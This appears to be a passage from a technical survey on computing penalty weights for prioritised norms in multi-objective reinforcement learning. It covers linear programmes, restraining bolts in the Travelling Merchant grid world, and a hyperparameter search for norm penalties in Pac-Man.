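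The second version needs a margin too. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring some slack in the first line for every state and action that their demonstrators never use. The designer needs slack only in the states that the target visits, because a rival must differ from the target in one of them. A slack of 0.1 in the starting state raises the weight in the example from 1.25 to 1.3.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen without a margin. The method also solves for weights and state values together, but it aims for fairness by maximising whichever objective comes out lowest. In one example, a state has three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The programme returns equal weights, under which the first two actions tie. The fairest policy chooses between them at random, but an agent that simply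 takes a best action may choose the first every time and earn nothing on the second objective. A margin cannot help here because the target policy itself mixes the tied actions. Park and colleagues instead change the problem by adding a bonus for randomness.

Kim and colleagues also allow a demonstrator to fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. A designer can use the same relaxation to measure how far a target policy is from optimal. In the garden, the corner route comes closest to optimal at w = 2, where it scores 3 and the edge route and the detour each score 4.

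### Costs and weaknesses

For a ranking of n objectives, the method requires solving n ordinary MDPs and one linear programme. In the seven-objective WalkRoom grid, where computing the convex hull took 4.8 hours, the designer would solve seven MDPs with at most 823,543 states each. If the agent had one move per dimension, the linear programme would have about five million inequalities but only six unknown weights.

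A designer who expects to change her mind is still better off computing the convex hull. The same hull works for every ranking, but this method needs a new target and a new linear programme each time. With three values, trying all six rankings requires solving up to 18 MDPs. The hull also shows her what other policies are available, which is useful if she has not settled on a target.

Both versions of the inequalities require a model of the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, whereas optimistic linear support can work with a solver that learns from experience. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest estimating policy values from sampled runs when there is no model, but any error in those estimates carries over to the thresholds. The designer cannot write down all the inequalities for a continuous state space. The slides propose sampling them, but the desired policy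 may then not be optimal in states outside the sample.

Even with a perfect model, the designer has to decide how close two approximate values must be to count as tied. If her tolerance is too small, she deletes an action that actually ties and may end up with the wrong target and an enormous weight, as in the earlier example with 8.001 in place of 8. If it is too large, she keeps a worse action, which a lower-ranked objective may then select. In a small MDP, she can avoid choosing a tolerance by calculating with exact fractions.

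### Weights chosen in advance

A designer can skip even the linear programme by making each weight a large enough multiple W of the next one down. Every deleted action ties with the target on the objectives above the one that eliminated it. Suppose it is also worse by at least g on that objective and better by at most B on any lower one. Then W = 1 + B/g is always enough, because the weighted loss outweighs the total weighted gain. In the two-step MDP, the largest gain is 2 and the smallest loss is 0.5, so W = 5. W only has to exceed 2 there, but 5 is still usable.

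This calculation uses gains and losses that she knows only after finding the target. To choose W beforehand, she needs an upper bound on B and a lower bound on g that follow from the description of the MDP. With rewards between −10 and 10 and γ = 0.9, all values lie between −100 and 100, so B is at most 200. Bounding g is harder because two unequal values can be extremely close.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, solve a similar problem with determinants. The solution of a system of linear equations with whole-number coefficients consists of fractions whose denominator is a determinant. If no such determinant exceeds D, two different solutions can't be closer than 1/D² on any objective with whole-number coefficients. Their weights are powers of

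W = 2AV·D² + 2

where A is the number of state-action pairs and V is a bound on the values. The product 2AV limits how much one solution can gain over another on any objective, so the formula has the same form as 1 + B/g.

Zhong and Ye's formula applies to their own linear programme, which finds the best policy when rewards and probabilities are uncertain. For an MDP with 20 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, that programme ranks 11,604 objectives. Even with no uncertainty, the formula for D contains the factorial of about 24 million, and that factorial has about 167 million digits.

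Applying the determinant argument to the designer's MDP gives a much smaller number. Suppose moves are deterministic and rewards are whole numbers. Multiplying the 20 value equations by 10 removes the fraction 0.9, and the absolute values of the coefficients in each equation then sum to at most 19. The determinant is therefore at most 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The values being compared now come from the same policy and share this determinant as a denominator, so it need not be squared. The value of a single departure adds one more factor of 10, which makes g at least 1/(3.8 × 10²⁶) and W about 7.5 × 10²⁸. With three ranked objectives, the top weight would be W², or more than 10⁵⁷.

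These weights are correct in exact arithmetic, but they are sized for near-ties that an ordinary environment is unlikely to contain. They can also cause differences in task value to be lost to rounding, because standard floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. If every route to the destination carried an unavoidable norm penalty of 1, a weight of 10²⁸ would make the totals for the detour (task value 4) and the slow detour (task value 3) identical after rounding.

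## Prioritised norms in the Travelling Merchant environment

The autonomous car receives penalties for events that happen in a single step, such as hitting a pedestrian, but many norms concern the order of events. If a merchant must visit the market before sunset, being in a field at sunset breaks the norm only if the merchant hasn't been to the market yet, so a penalty based only on the merchant's current position cannot express this norm. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute weights for norms of this kind, including norms that conflict.

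They test the method in Travelling Merchant, a grid world that extends Barrett and Narayanan's resource-gathering problem. The agent, a merchant, collects wood and ore and carries them to a market on the other side of the map. It earns a reward for each resource it collects and each item it unloads at the market, and loses reward if it unloads anywhere else. When bandits attack it in dangerous areas, it can fight, give up its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in these experiments. Without norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits on the way.

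### From a norm to a penalty

The method builds on the restraining bolt from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. A restraining bolt is a list of formulas, each paired with a reward that the agent receives when its history makes the formula true. The formulas are written in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events.

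*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reverses this idea. Its normative restraining bolt contains violation specifications, which are formulas that become true when the agent breaks a norm, and attaches a penalty to each. The paper covers three kinds of obligation. In the table, β is the event that triggers the obligation, α is what the agent must do and δ is the deadline. "A until B" means A holds in every step before B happens.

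| Obligation | What the agent must do | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | α in the same step as β | eventually (β and not α) |
| Achievement | α at least once between β and δ | eventually (β and (not α until δ)) |
| Maintenance | α in every step from β to δ | eventually (β and (not δ until not α)) |

Visiting the market before sunset is an achievement obligation that begins when the merchant is at home. Its violation specification is "eventually (at home and (not at market until sundown))".

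A program then translates each formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the events of each step and moves between a fixed number of states. For the sunset norm, three states are enough:

- Idle: the merchant has no visit to make.
- Pending: it has been at home and has not yet reached the market.
- Violated: the sun has set while the visit was pending.

The designer adds the automaton's current state to the MDP's state. A merchant who still has to visit the market is then in a different state from one in the same field who has already been to the market, so at sunset an ordinary reward function can penalise only the merchant with the pending visit.

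The enlarged MDP can have one state for every combination of an original state and a state from each automaton. With 1,000 original states and two automata of three and two states, it can have up to 6,000 states. A complicated formula can also translate into a very large automaton, but Neufeld and colleagues find that the automata for most norms stay manageable.

An "eventually" formula that has become true stays true, so an automaton would normally remain in its violated state permanently. The merchant would then receive the same penalties whether or not it broke the norm again. To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. The automaton returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, and to its previous state for maintenance obligations, which the merchant can break repeatedly before the deadline.

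Because of the resets, no automaton stays in its violated state, which also makes the MDP smaller than the size calculated from the formula. The sunset automaton is always either idle or pending, and the automaton for "never enter a dangerous area" has only one state left. For these two norms, the 6,000 combinations shrink to at most 2,000.

In each step, the agent receives

R′ = R − r₁v₁ − … − r_N v_N

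where R is the task reward, vᵢ is 1 if the step violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the penalty for that norm. This is a scalarised reward with weight 1 on the task and rᵢ on norm i. A policy's value for a norm is minus the expected discounted number of violations, so finding the penalties is again a matter of finding weights.

### Why violations are punished

Rewarding compliance instead can give the agent a reason to waste time. A rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not extract wood" is true whenever the agent is not at a tree, so an agent rewarded for every step in which the rule is true can collect rewards by doing nothing.

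Neufeld and colleagues (2024) show with a small example that no size of reward may work. A merchant in a dangerous area can go on to collect ore, pass a tree and reach the market. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells. A norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant receives r for every step in which it does not break this norm. With a discount factor of 0.9, there are two conditions on r:

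- Obeying the norm is better than taking the wood only if r is above 103.1.
- Going to market is better than staying among the bandits only if r is below 60.0.

A merchant that stays makes 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collects r each time and loses 50 when its damage reaches the limit. No r meets both conditions. At a discount factor of 0.8, any r between 76.2 and 123.3 would satisfy both, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the task.

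Penalties remove the conflict. The merchant still needs a penalty above 103.1 to leave the wood alone, but staying among the bandits is now worth about −10, the discounted value of losing 50. Collecting and selling the ore is worth about 75, whatever the penalty.

Rewarding each compliant step with r has the same effect as subtracting r for each violation and adding a bonus of r for every step the episode lasts. If all episodes had the same length, the total bonus would be the same for every policy and wouldn't affect their ranking. It distorts the merchant's choice because stalling makes the episode longer and so increases the bonus.

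### Compliance with and without conflicts

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it has the best attainable value on every norm. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. The best attainable value may be below 0, since some violations may be unavoidable. The ethical policies of the Public Civility Game had to meet the same standard for norms and praise.

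A maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted number of violations, but not necessarily the total number. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, slightly less than one violation now. An agent may therefore break a norm twice later to avoid breaking it once immediately. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by two of the paper's authors, states that an agent with optimal behaviour violates norms as little as possible, which is true only of the discounted number.

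When norms conflict, there may be no maximally compliant policy. The merchant has to cross a dangerous area to reach the market, so it cannot both arrive before sunset and stay out of danger. For such cases, Neufeld and colleagues introduce the ordered normative restraining bolt, in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm sets the penalties. The target is a prioritised compliance policy, which is lexicographically best under this ranking and therefore always exists in a finite MDP.

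The definition ranks only the norms, so a merchant that obeys them all but earns nothing would also satisfy it. The weights rule out that merchant because the task has weight 1 and an optimal agent picks the policy with the highest task value among those with equal norm values. The task therefore always ranks below all the norms, whereas the designer of the autonomous car could rank it above some of the moral values.

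### Minimising the sum of the weights

Like the method for the autonomous car, the algorithm computes the partial convex hull, picks the target and solves a linear programme. In the same notation, the programme is:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w · V\*(s) ≥ w · V(s) + ε for every rival on the partial hull and every state s,

rᵢ > 0 for every norm i,

where w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1).

The programme for the autonomous car minimised the target's weighted value instead. Neufeld and colleagues changed this because a norm's best possible value is 0, and a target that reaches 0 puts no limit on the penalties, as in the car's case.

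The old objective works even worse when the target has to break a norm. Suppose the merchant has three plans, with no discounting and the invented values below, where r₁ is the penalty for missing the market before sunset and r₂ is the penalty for entering a dangerous area.

| Plan | Task | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross two dangerous areas | 100 | 0 | 2 | 100 − 2r₂ |
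| Cross only the unavoidable one (target) | 45 | 0 | 1 | 45 − r₂ |
| Stay near home | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 − r₁ |

The target beats the plan with two dangerous areas when r₂ > 55, and it beats staying near home when r₁ > r₂ − 42. The designer can add the same amount to both penalties without breaking either condition, and each increase lowers the target's weighted value, 45 − r₂. Minimising that value would therefore raise the penalties without limit. Minimising their sum gives r₁ just above 13 and r₂ just above 55.

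Rounding these penalties up can undo the solution. With a margin of 0.01, the programme returns r₁ = 13.02 and r₂ = 55.01. If both are rounded up to one decimal place, to 13.1 and 55.1, the target and staying near home both score −10.1. The target incurs the penalty for danger, so a larger r₂ lowers its score. A designer who rounds should check the inequalities again.

### Market before sunset

In the first experiment, the merchant's highest-ranked norm is to visit the market before sunset, and its other norm is to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. When avoiding dangerous areas is its only norm, the merchant circles near its home until the episode ends.

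For the two norms together, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) report penalties of 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, both rounded up. After 10,000 episodes of Q-learning with these penalties, the merchant crosses the unavoidable dangerous area and arrives before sunset. It avoids another dangerous area further on, although the route through that area offers more resources.

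The higher-ranked norm has about a quarter of the weight of the lower-ranked one. In the invented example, this can happen because the penalty for danger has to outweigh the extra resources on the more dangerous route. The task reward already provides much of the incentive to reach the market, so the penalty for missing it only has to make up the difference between the danger penalty and what the merchant earns by trading.

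If the merchant had to break one of the two norms on another map, it would break the higher-ranked one, all else being equal, as with the car at the roadworks.

The computation took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used less than 256 GB of memory. The other two experiments ran on an ordinary 16 GB machine. Neufeld and colleagues say this preparation requires a lot of computation, mostly because of the hull, which the method from the last section does not need.

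The computation also requires a model of the environment, because convex hull value iteration uses the transition probabilities. The designer therefore has to know these probabilities before the agent starts to learn, although Neufeld and colleagues present their work as an approach for agents that learn without a model, as Q-learning does.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, later searched for the merchant's weights using trial runs, a method the next section covers. They found different weights but the same policy.

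### Ties in the optimality proof

The central theorem of Neufeld and colleagues (2025) is that every policy optimal under the computed weights is a prioritised compliance policy. In their proof, they set the margin ε to zero, observe that the target satisfies the resulting inequalities, and conclude that any optimal policy must also be a prioritised compliance policy.

That conclusion does not follow, because a margin of zero allows ties. In the invented example, penalties of 13 and 55 satisfy every inequality with ε = 0, but all three plans then score −10. Staying near home is therefore optimal at these weights, even though it breaks the highest-ranked norm.

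With a positive margin, the claim holds for an agent that begins in the starting state. Every competing value vector on the hull then scores at least ε less than the target, so any policy that matches the target's score must have the same value vector, and therefore the same expected discounted violations of every norm. The algorithm uses a positive margin, so the mistake affects the proof but not the published weights.

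### States off the path

The theorem also guarantees a prioritised compliance policy from every state, so the linear programme has one inequality for each rival policy in each state. As written, these inequalities usually have no solution, because policies that differ early on may have equal values later. The 2021 condition for the Public Civility Game has the same problem.

In practice, Neufeld and colleagues use only the inequalities for states in which the agent can start. This makes the programme solvable and much smaller, but the weights then guarantee compliance only in states the merchant can reach by following the target policy. They may be too small in other states.

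In the last section's example, a weight of 1.25 was enough from the start state, but a weight of 3 was needed from a state that the target policy never entered. Likewise, a merchant that complies on its usual route may break a norm if it starts elsewhere or a road closure forces it onto another route.

This matters more when the agent is likely to leave its planned path. The merchant starts at home on a fixed map, so the shortcut is reasonable in these experiments. For a robot that people may move or obstruct, the designer can instead use the last section's inequalities for single departures, which cover every state.

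### A duty that applies after a violation

Philosophers call an obligation contrary-to-duty if it applies only after the agent has broken another one. Robohub gives the example of a driver who should keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer, she should slow down to leave more space in front.

A single formula handles such obligations badly. Suppose a designer requires the merchant always to avoid dangerous areas and always to give up its goods when bandits attack it there. A merchant that avoids dangerous areas satisfies the whole formula. Once it enters one, the formula is false whatever it does next, so it has no reason to give up its goods. With a separate penalty for each obligation, it still has a reason to do so, because refusing would add a second penalty.

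In the second experiment, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) use these two norms and set up the environment so that the merchant has to keep moving towards the market. The computed penalties are 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload during an attack. The merchant crosses the unavoidable dangerous area, unloads its goods there and avoids the next one. The ranking of the norms makes no difference because they do not conflict, since a merchant that stays out of danger cannot break the other norm either.

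The 2024 paper used hand-set penalties of 5 and 120 for the same norms, both more than 1.7 times the computed values. The hand-set penalties produced the same behaviour, so the main benefit of computing penalties is that the designer doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

The penalty for entering a dangerous area is 2.9 here, compared with 57.5 in the first experiment. The duty to unload probably explains much of the difference. In the first experiment, the merchant could fight the bandits and keep everything it had collected, so the designer needed a large penalty to deter it. Here, a merchant that enters either loses its goods or incurs a penalty of 67.7, so the extra resources are worth much less to it. The forced movement may also contribute, since it prevents the merchant from staying near home. A designer who adds or removes one norm may therefore have to recompute the penalties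 for the others.

### A permission that starts late

The third experiment forbids extracting wood, but a permission that comes into force after 15 steps lets the merchant take one piece. The ban's violation specification is "eventually (at tree and extract)", and the permission's exception specification is "eventually (at tree and no wood in the inventory and extract)".

The computed penalty for breaking the ban is 88.1. Neufeld and colleagues then give the permission a weight of −88.1, so the merchant receives a reward of 88.1 when the exception applies. This reward cancels the penalty, so taking the first piece of wood carries no net penalty. The merchant cannot gain from the exception, because every action that meets its conditions also breaks the ban.

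The merchant leaves the first tree alone because the permission is not yet in force. It later extracts wood from another tree and obeys the ban from then on.

Here the designer has to foresee each exception and write it down. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) extends the ordered bolts to unforeseen cases by permitting a violation whenever the values behind the norms justify it.

### Suspending a norm without retraining

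Neufeld and colleagues (2025) store a separate table of action values for each norm and for the task, so that the designer can switch norms on and off. The agent normally takes the weighted sum of these values and chooses the action with the highest total. To suspend a norm, the designer leaves its values out of the sum. They note that the designer may have to solve the linear programme again but need not recompute the hull.

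However, the stored values describe what happens if the agent takes an action and then follows its old policy, which still obeys the suspended norm. Removing the norm's values from the sum changes how the agent judges its next action, but the remaining values are still based on the old policy for all later actions.

Suppose the merchant can take a road worth 3 or enter a forest. In the forest, it can extract wood worth 10 or walk on and earn 1. Violating a ban on extracting wood carries a penalty of 20, so the old policy would walk on. The stored task values at the start are therefore 3 for the road and 1 for the forest.

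If the designer lifts the ban, the best plan is to enter the forest and extract the wood, which is worth 10. But the merchant compares the stored values, 3 and 1, and takes the road. If it had started in the forest, it would have extracted the wood, because the stored value of that action is already 10.

Choosing actions this way amounts to one round of policy improvement, a standard step in solving MDPs. If the stored values are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as the old one under the new weights, but it may not be optimal. The third experiment does not test the difficult case, because the merchant only has to decide whether to extract wood at a tree it has already reached.

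The merchant also cannot prepare for a permission that is about to start, because at each step it uses only the norms in force at that moment. At step 14, for example, it would walk past a tree from which it could take wood one step later.

A designer who needs an optimal policy after the norms change has to retrain the agent with the new weights. If the agent should also prepare for a scheduled change, she has to include the time in the MDP's state.

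## Weight search with deep learning in Pac-Man

Computing the merchant's penalties took two and a half hours on a small map, but the same computation is infeasible for the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze has 55 food pellets, each either eaten or not, so there are up to 2⁵⁵ (about 3.6 × 10¹⁶) combinations. Convex hull value iteration would need a set of value vectors for every combination that can occur. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) therefore train agents under many different penalties and keep the penalties whose agents behave best.

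### The game and its norms

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 cells in which two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. It earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, which wins the game. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost catches it, which ends the game. Two power pellets scare the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat a ghost for 200 points. The highest possible score is 1,795, which requires eating four ghosts. Without eating any ghosts, the maximum is 995.

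Neufeld and colleagues combine four norms in six ways:

- The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission lets Pac-Man eat the blue ghost. Together with the vegan norm, it makes a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, for whom only the orange ghost is off limits.
- The hungry norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- The penalty norm requires Pac-Man to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost.

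The hungry and vegan norms conflict, and the hungry norm ranks higher. The best Pac-Man can do under both is to eat exactly one ghost, early in the game.

As in the merchant's case, automata detect the violations, and their states are part of the agent's input. The rest of the input is 83 features of the game, such as the location of the nearest food. Two methods replace the Q-learning table. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of taking each action and limits how far each update can change it.

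### How the search works

The search treats every penalty as a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer fixes before training. Neufeld and colleagues first use hand-set penalties to choose a learning method and a training length for each combination of norms. They then run the following loop 100 times per combination:

1. An optimisation program proposes penalties between 50 and 5,000, favouring values like those that have worked well so far.
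2. The agent learns five policies from scratch under these penalties.
3. Each policy plays 1,000 games.
4. A metric turns the average score and the average number of violations into one number.

The penalties with the highest metric win. The metric is

ζ = S/S_max + Σ b^rank(i) × (1 − vᵢ/mᵢ)

Here S/S_max is the average game reward as a fraction of the highest possible, vᵢ is the average number of violations of norm i per game, and mᵢ is the largest possible number of violations per game. Each norm has rank 1 or 2, with 2 the higher rank, and two norms can share a rank. The search uses b = 10, so full compliance with a norm of rank 2 counts for 100, full compliance with a norm of rank 1 for 10, and a perfect score for 1.

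Training one policy for 20 million steps, the length used for the hungry and vegan norms together, takes about five hours on one processor core. A full search at that length therefore takes about 2,500 core-hours, a thousand times as long as the merchant's computation.

### The risk argument against strict ranking

The metric also replaces the strict ranking that the merchant's designer used. Neufeld and colleagues object that a strict ranking fails when every useful action carries some risk. Their example is a self-driving car that, like the autonomous car for which parking became the target, never leaves the garage. It therefore fails to do its task or follow any lower-ranked norm that requires driving.

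Suppose a patient has been promised a car ride to an appointment. The car's first priority is to avoid collisions, and its second is to keep the appointment. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | Task value | Missed appointments | Collisions | Metric at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Drive carefully | 8 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 110.2 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 109.9 |

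The strict ranking selects the garage, while the metric, with a highest task value of 10 and at most one violation of each norm, selects careful driving.

The value of b determines how relaxed the ranking is. In this example, fast driving wins when b is below about 7.4, careful driving wins from there to about 951, and the garage wins above that. By Sherali and Soyster's theorem, a large enough b always reproduces the strict ranking, so the relaxed version works only because b stays well below that level.

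The argument counts against using rankings to choose the target policy, but not against using weights to make that policy optimal. With a weight of 1 on the task and no penalty for missed appointments, any collision penalty between about 222 and 8,000 makes careful driving optimal. A designer who could list the three plans could pick careful driving and solve for the penalties directly. In Pac-Man she cannot list all the policies, so she needs a rule for comparing the ones the search finds.

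Neufeld and colleagues test how b affects compliance with the hungry and vegetarian norms. Raising b only marginally improves compliance with the higher-ranked hungry norm but sharply increases violations of the vegetarian norm. The selected penalties change at b values of about 6.9, 11.5 and 61, so a designer who chose 12 instead of 10 would get different penalties.

### The weights inside the metric

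The metric is a weighted sum of the score and the violations, so the designer chooses weights before the search begins. For the hungry and vegetarian norms, missing the hungry deadline lowers the metric by 100, as much as losing 179,500 points. Eating one orange ghost, out of a possible two, lowers it by 5, as much as losing 8,975 points. If discounting made no difference and the agent learned perfectly, penalties of 179,500 and 8,975 would produce the policy with the highest metric without a search.

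Both numbers lie outside the range of the search. The search is useful because the agent does not learn perfectly. It finds the penalties that work best for a particular learner and amount of training, and these can be much smaller than the penalties implied by the designer's intended trade-offs. For the vegan norm alone, the metric implies a penalty of about 4,490 per ghost, but the search selected 1,637.

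A designer would also need to search for weights if the metric weren't a weighted sum, such as the highest score among policies that miss the hungry deadline in at most 5% of games. That metric does not translate directly into penalties.

Even 1,637 is far more than the 200 points for eating a ghost. A penalty slightly above 200 cancels the gain from eating a ghost on purpose, but Pac-Man can also run into a scared ghost by accident. A ten-step detour that lowers this risk by one percentage point increases the expected reward only if the penalty exceeds 1,200.

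### Violations and scores

For the final test, Neufeld and colleagues train 20 new policies with each set of selected penalties and test each policy on 10,000 games. They do not reuse the search results because the best of 100 trials usually does well partly by luck. The table shows the learner used in the search for each combination. Where there are several norms, it lists the violations in the same order as the norms' names.

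| Norms | Learner | Violations per game | Without penalties | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 3.71 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 1.85 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 0.73 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.036, 1.03 | 0.73, 3.64 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 0.173, 0.206 | 0.65, 1.85 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, penalty, vegan | PPO | 0.033, 0.003, 1.10 | 0.73, 3.39, 3.64 | 90% | 1,030 |

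Agents trained without penalties win about 85% of their games and score about 1,490. The vegan agent scores far less, mostly because it gives up the points for eating ghosts. It reaches 87% of the maximum score possible without eating ghosts, while the agents trained without penalties reach 83% of their own maximum.

Under the conflicting hungry and vegan norms, the PPO agent eats close to the ideal of one ghost per game. The hungry and vegetarian norms do not conflict, because Pac-Man can satisfy both by eating the blue ghost, but the DQN agent still misses the hungry norm's deadline in 17% of games.

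Neufeld and colleagues also compare their agents with two earlier systems, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which use a logic-based planner to correct norm violations. On the vegan norm, the DQN agent has 0.009 violations per game, against 0.19 for policy fixes and 0.06 for OFTEN-DEEPRL. On the vegetarian norm, OFTEN-DEEPRL has fewer violations than the DQN agent, 0.03 against 0.053, but a lower score. The penalty method doesn't need the abstract model of the game that the planners require, but it assumes that the agent can always tell which events have occurred.

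Learning from screen images worked for single norms. A DQN agent that saw only the images and the states of the automata ate fewer than one ghost per thousand games under the vegan norm. Training failed when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between passing up a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points, which makes it hard for the agent to connect the two.

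### Whether the size of a punishment matters

The need to search for weights is compatible with Neufeld's 2022 paper, which describes its approach as effective regardless of the magnitude of the punishment. As noted earlier, changing the penalty only rescales every policy's norm value, so the same policies count as ethical. But an agent maximising a weighted sum will not necessarily choose one of them. The 2022 experiments do not test whether the size of the penalty affects that choice, since they all use the same penalty.

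Neufeld trained agents with two methods. The weighted method learns separate values for the task and the norm and takes the action with the highest weighted sum, so the designer still has to find a suitable weight. For example, if eating a ghost earns 200 points and incurs a penalty of 1, the penalty outweighs the points only when its weight exceeds 200.

The other method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, avoids weights. In each state, it works as follows:

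1. Replace any norm value above a chosen threshold with the threshold itself.
2. Keep the actions with the highest resulting norm value.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest task value.

Neufeld sets the threshold to 0. Norm values never exceed 0, so the first step changes nothing and the method follows a strict ranking. Multiplying all norm values by 50 doesn't change their order, so the size of the punishment doesn't matter with this method.

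In a miniature maze with one ghost and 11 pellets, the two methods gave identical results. Their agents won 82% of games, compared with 68.5% for an agent without the norm. They ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 without the norm, so neither method came close to eliminating violations.

In a larger maze, Neufeld estimated the values from features of the game instead of storing them in a table. The weighted agent won 92% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game, down from 1.67 without the norm. With the threshold at 0, the thresholded agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the norm.

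That agent stayed put, like the car in the garage, but the risk it avoided may not have been real. Pac-Man can eat a ghost only after taking a power pellet, and it needs only the food pellets to win. If it can reach all the food without touching a power pellet, it can win with no risk of a violation. Staying put and playing safely would then have equal norm values, and the agent should choose between them based on the task. But small errors in the estimated values can break such a tie. An action with an estimated norm value of −0.001 loses to one at 0, however much better it is for the task.

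### Thresholds and tolerances instead of weights

A lower threshold can prevent this paralysis. If each collision has a norm value of −1, a threshold of −0.002 makes the garage and careful driving tie, because both have at most 0.002 expected collisions. Fast driving is ruled out because it has 0.01. Careful driving is then chosen because of the appointment. The designer has to state how much risk is acceptable, which may be easier for her than choosing a weight.

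Schiehl (2023) used a tolerance in a similar way. His agent keeps every action whose norm value is within a fixed distance of the best, then picks among them by task value. Five such agents, each using a deep Q-network, won 95% of their games on average in the miniature maze and ate about one ghost per thousand games.

In a maze with 97 pellets, the same method won only 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. This is weak evidence against ranking with a tolerance, because an ordinary deep Q-network with the same training won only 17%. The ordinary network won 68% after six times as many training games, so both agents had probably trained too little.

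With thresholds and tolerances, the size of the punishment matters again, so the designer still has to choose it. A tolerance of 1 allows a whole ghost if the punishment is 1 per ghost, but only a hundredth of a ghost if it is 100. A tolerance also applies at every decision, so small concessions can add up over a long game.

### What large penalties do to learning

The vegan norm is the cleanest test of large penalties because there is no second norm to trade off against. As the penalty rises, violations and the score both fall and then level off. Neufeld and colleagues report no further loss after that, although the search went up to 5,000, which is 25 times the value of a ghost. The agent with the selected penalty also wins more games than agents trained without a penalty.

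With two norms, large penalties do more harm. A high vegan penalty increases violations of the hungry norm, and high penalties for either norm lower the score. Even a perfect learner would show some of these effects. If the penalty is 3,000 for eating a ghost and 1,000 for missing the deadline, Pac-Man should miss the deadline rather than eat a ghost, since the ghost earns only 200 points. The results therefore do not show how much of the harm comes from difficulty in learning.

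Large penalties could plausibly impair learning. Schiehl explains that updating a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for other states, sometimes wrongly. A penalty of 5,000 produces a much larger error to correct than a pellet worth 10, so it could lower the estimated value of many harmless nearby states.

The DQN agent's results under the hungry and vegan norms are consistent with this explanation. The vegan norm forbids eating a ghost, and the hungry norm takes effect only at 100 points, so an agent that does very little complies with both. With the penalties selected for PPO, the DQN agent won 18% of its games and averaged 44 points. It missed the hungry deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in at least half of its games it avoided both penalties by neither eating a ghost nor reaching 100 points.

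All of these experiments used weights far smaller than those from the determinant argument, which exceed 10²⁸. A plateau up to 5,000 is no reason to expect that a neural network could learn with weights that large.

### What a sampled search cannot guarantee

With exact methods, the weights determine which policies are optimal, whatever algorithm the agent uses to learn. In Pac-Man, under the hungry and vegan norms, a PPO agent ate about one ghost per game, while a DQN agent trained with the same penalties ate about one every eleven games. One of the two agents therefore missed the policy with the higher total reward by a wide margin. Neufeld and colleagues write that any policy learned with their penalties lies on the convex hull, but this holds only for learners that find the optimum. A designer who changes the learning algorithm should repeat the weight search.

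The search may also miss better penalties within its range. For the hungry and vegetarian norms, the paper reports an alternative set of penalties without explaining its origin. With these, the DQN agent's violations fall from 0.173 to 0.078 for the hungry norm and from 0.206 to 0.052 for the vegetarian norm, while the score drops by only about 40 points. The metric at b = 10 works out to about 102.6 for the alternative penalties and 92.4 for the selected ones. The search relies on an average over five policies, so one or two that train badly can easily mislead it.

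With deep learning, a designer has to estimate compliance from sample games. If a policy breaks no norm in 1,000 independent games, its violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per game, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the designer would need about three million games without a violation. The result applies only to the policy tested, since another policy trained with the same penalties may behave differently.

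The search also does not favour small penalties, because the metric does not include their size. The designer could subtract a small multiple of the penalties' sum from the metric, so that the search would favour the lower end of a plateau like the vegan one.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. The linear programme for a known policy shows when no weights can make that policy optimal. But if 100 trials produce no acceptable agent, the behaviour may be impossible to obtain with any penalties, the search range may have been too narrow, or the training may have been too short.

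## One ethical weight for several learners in the Gathering Game

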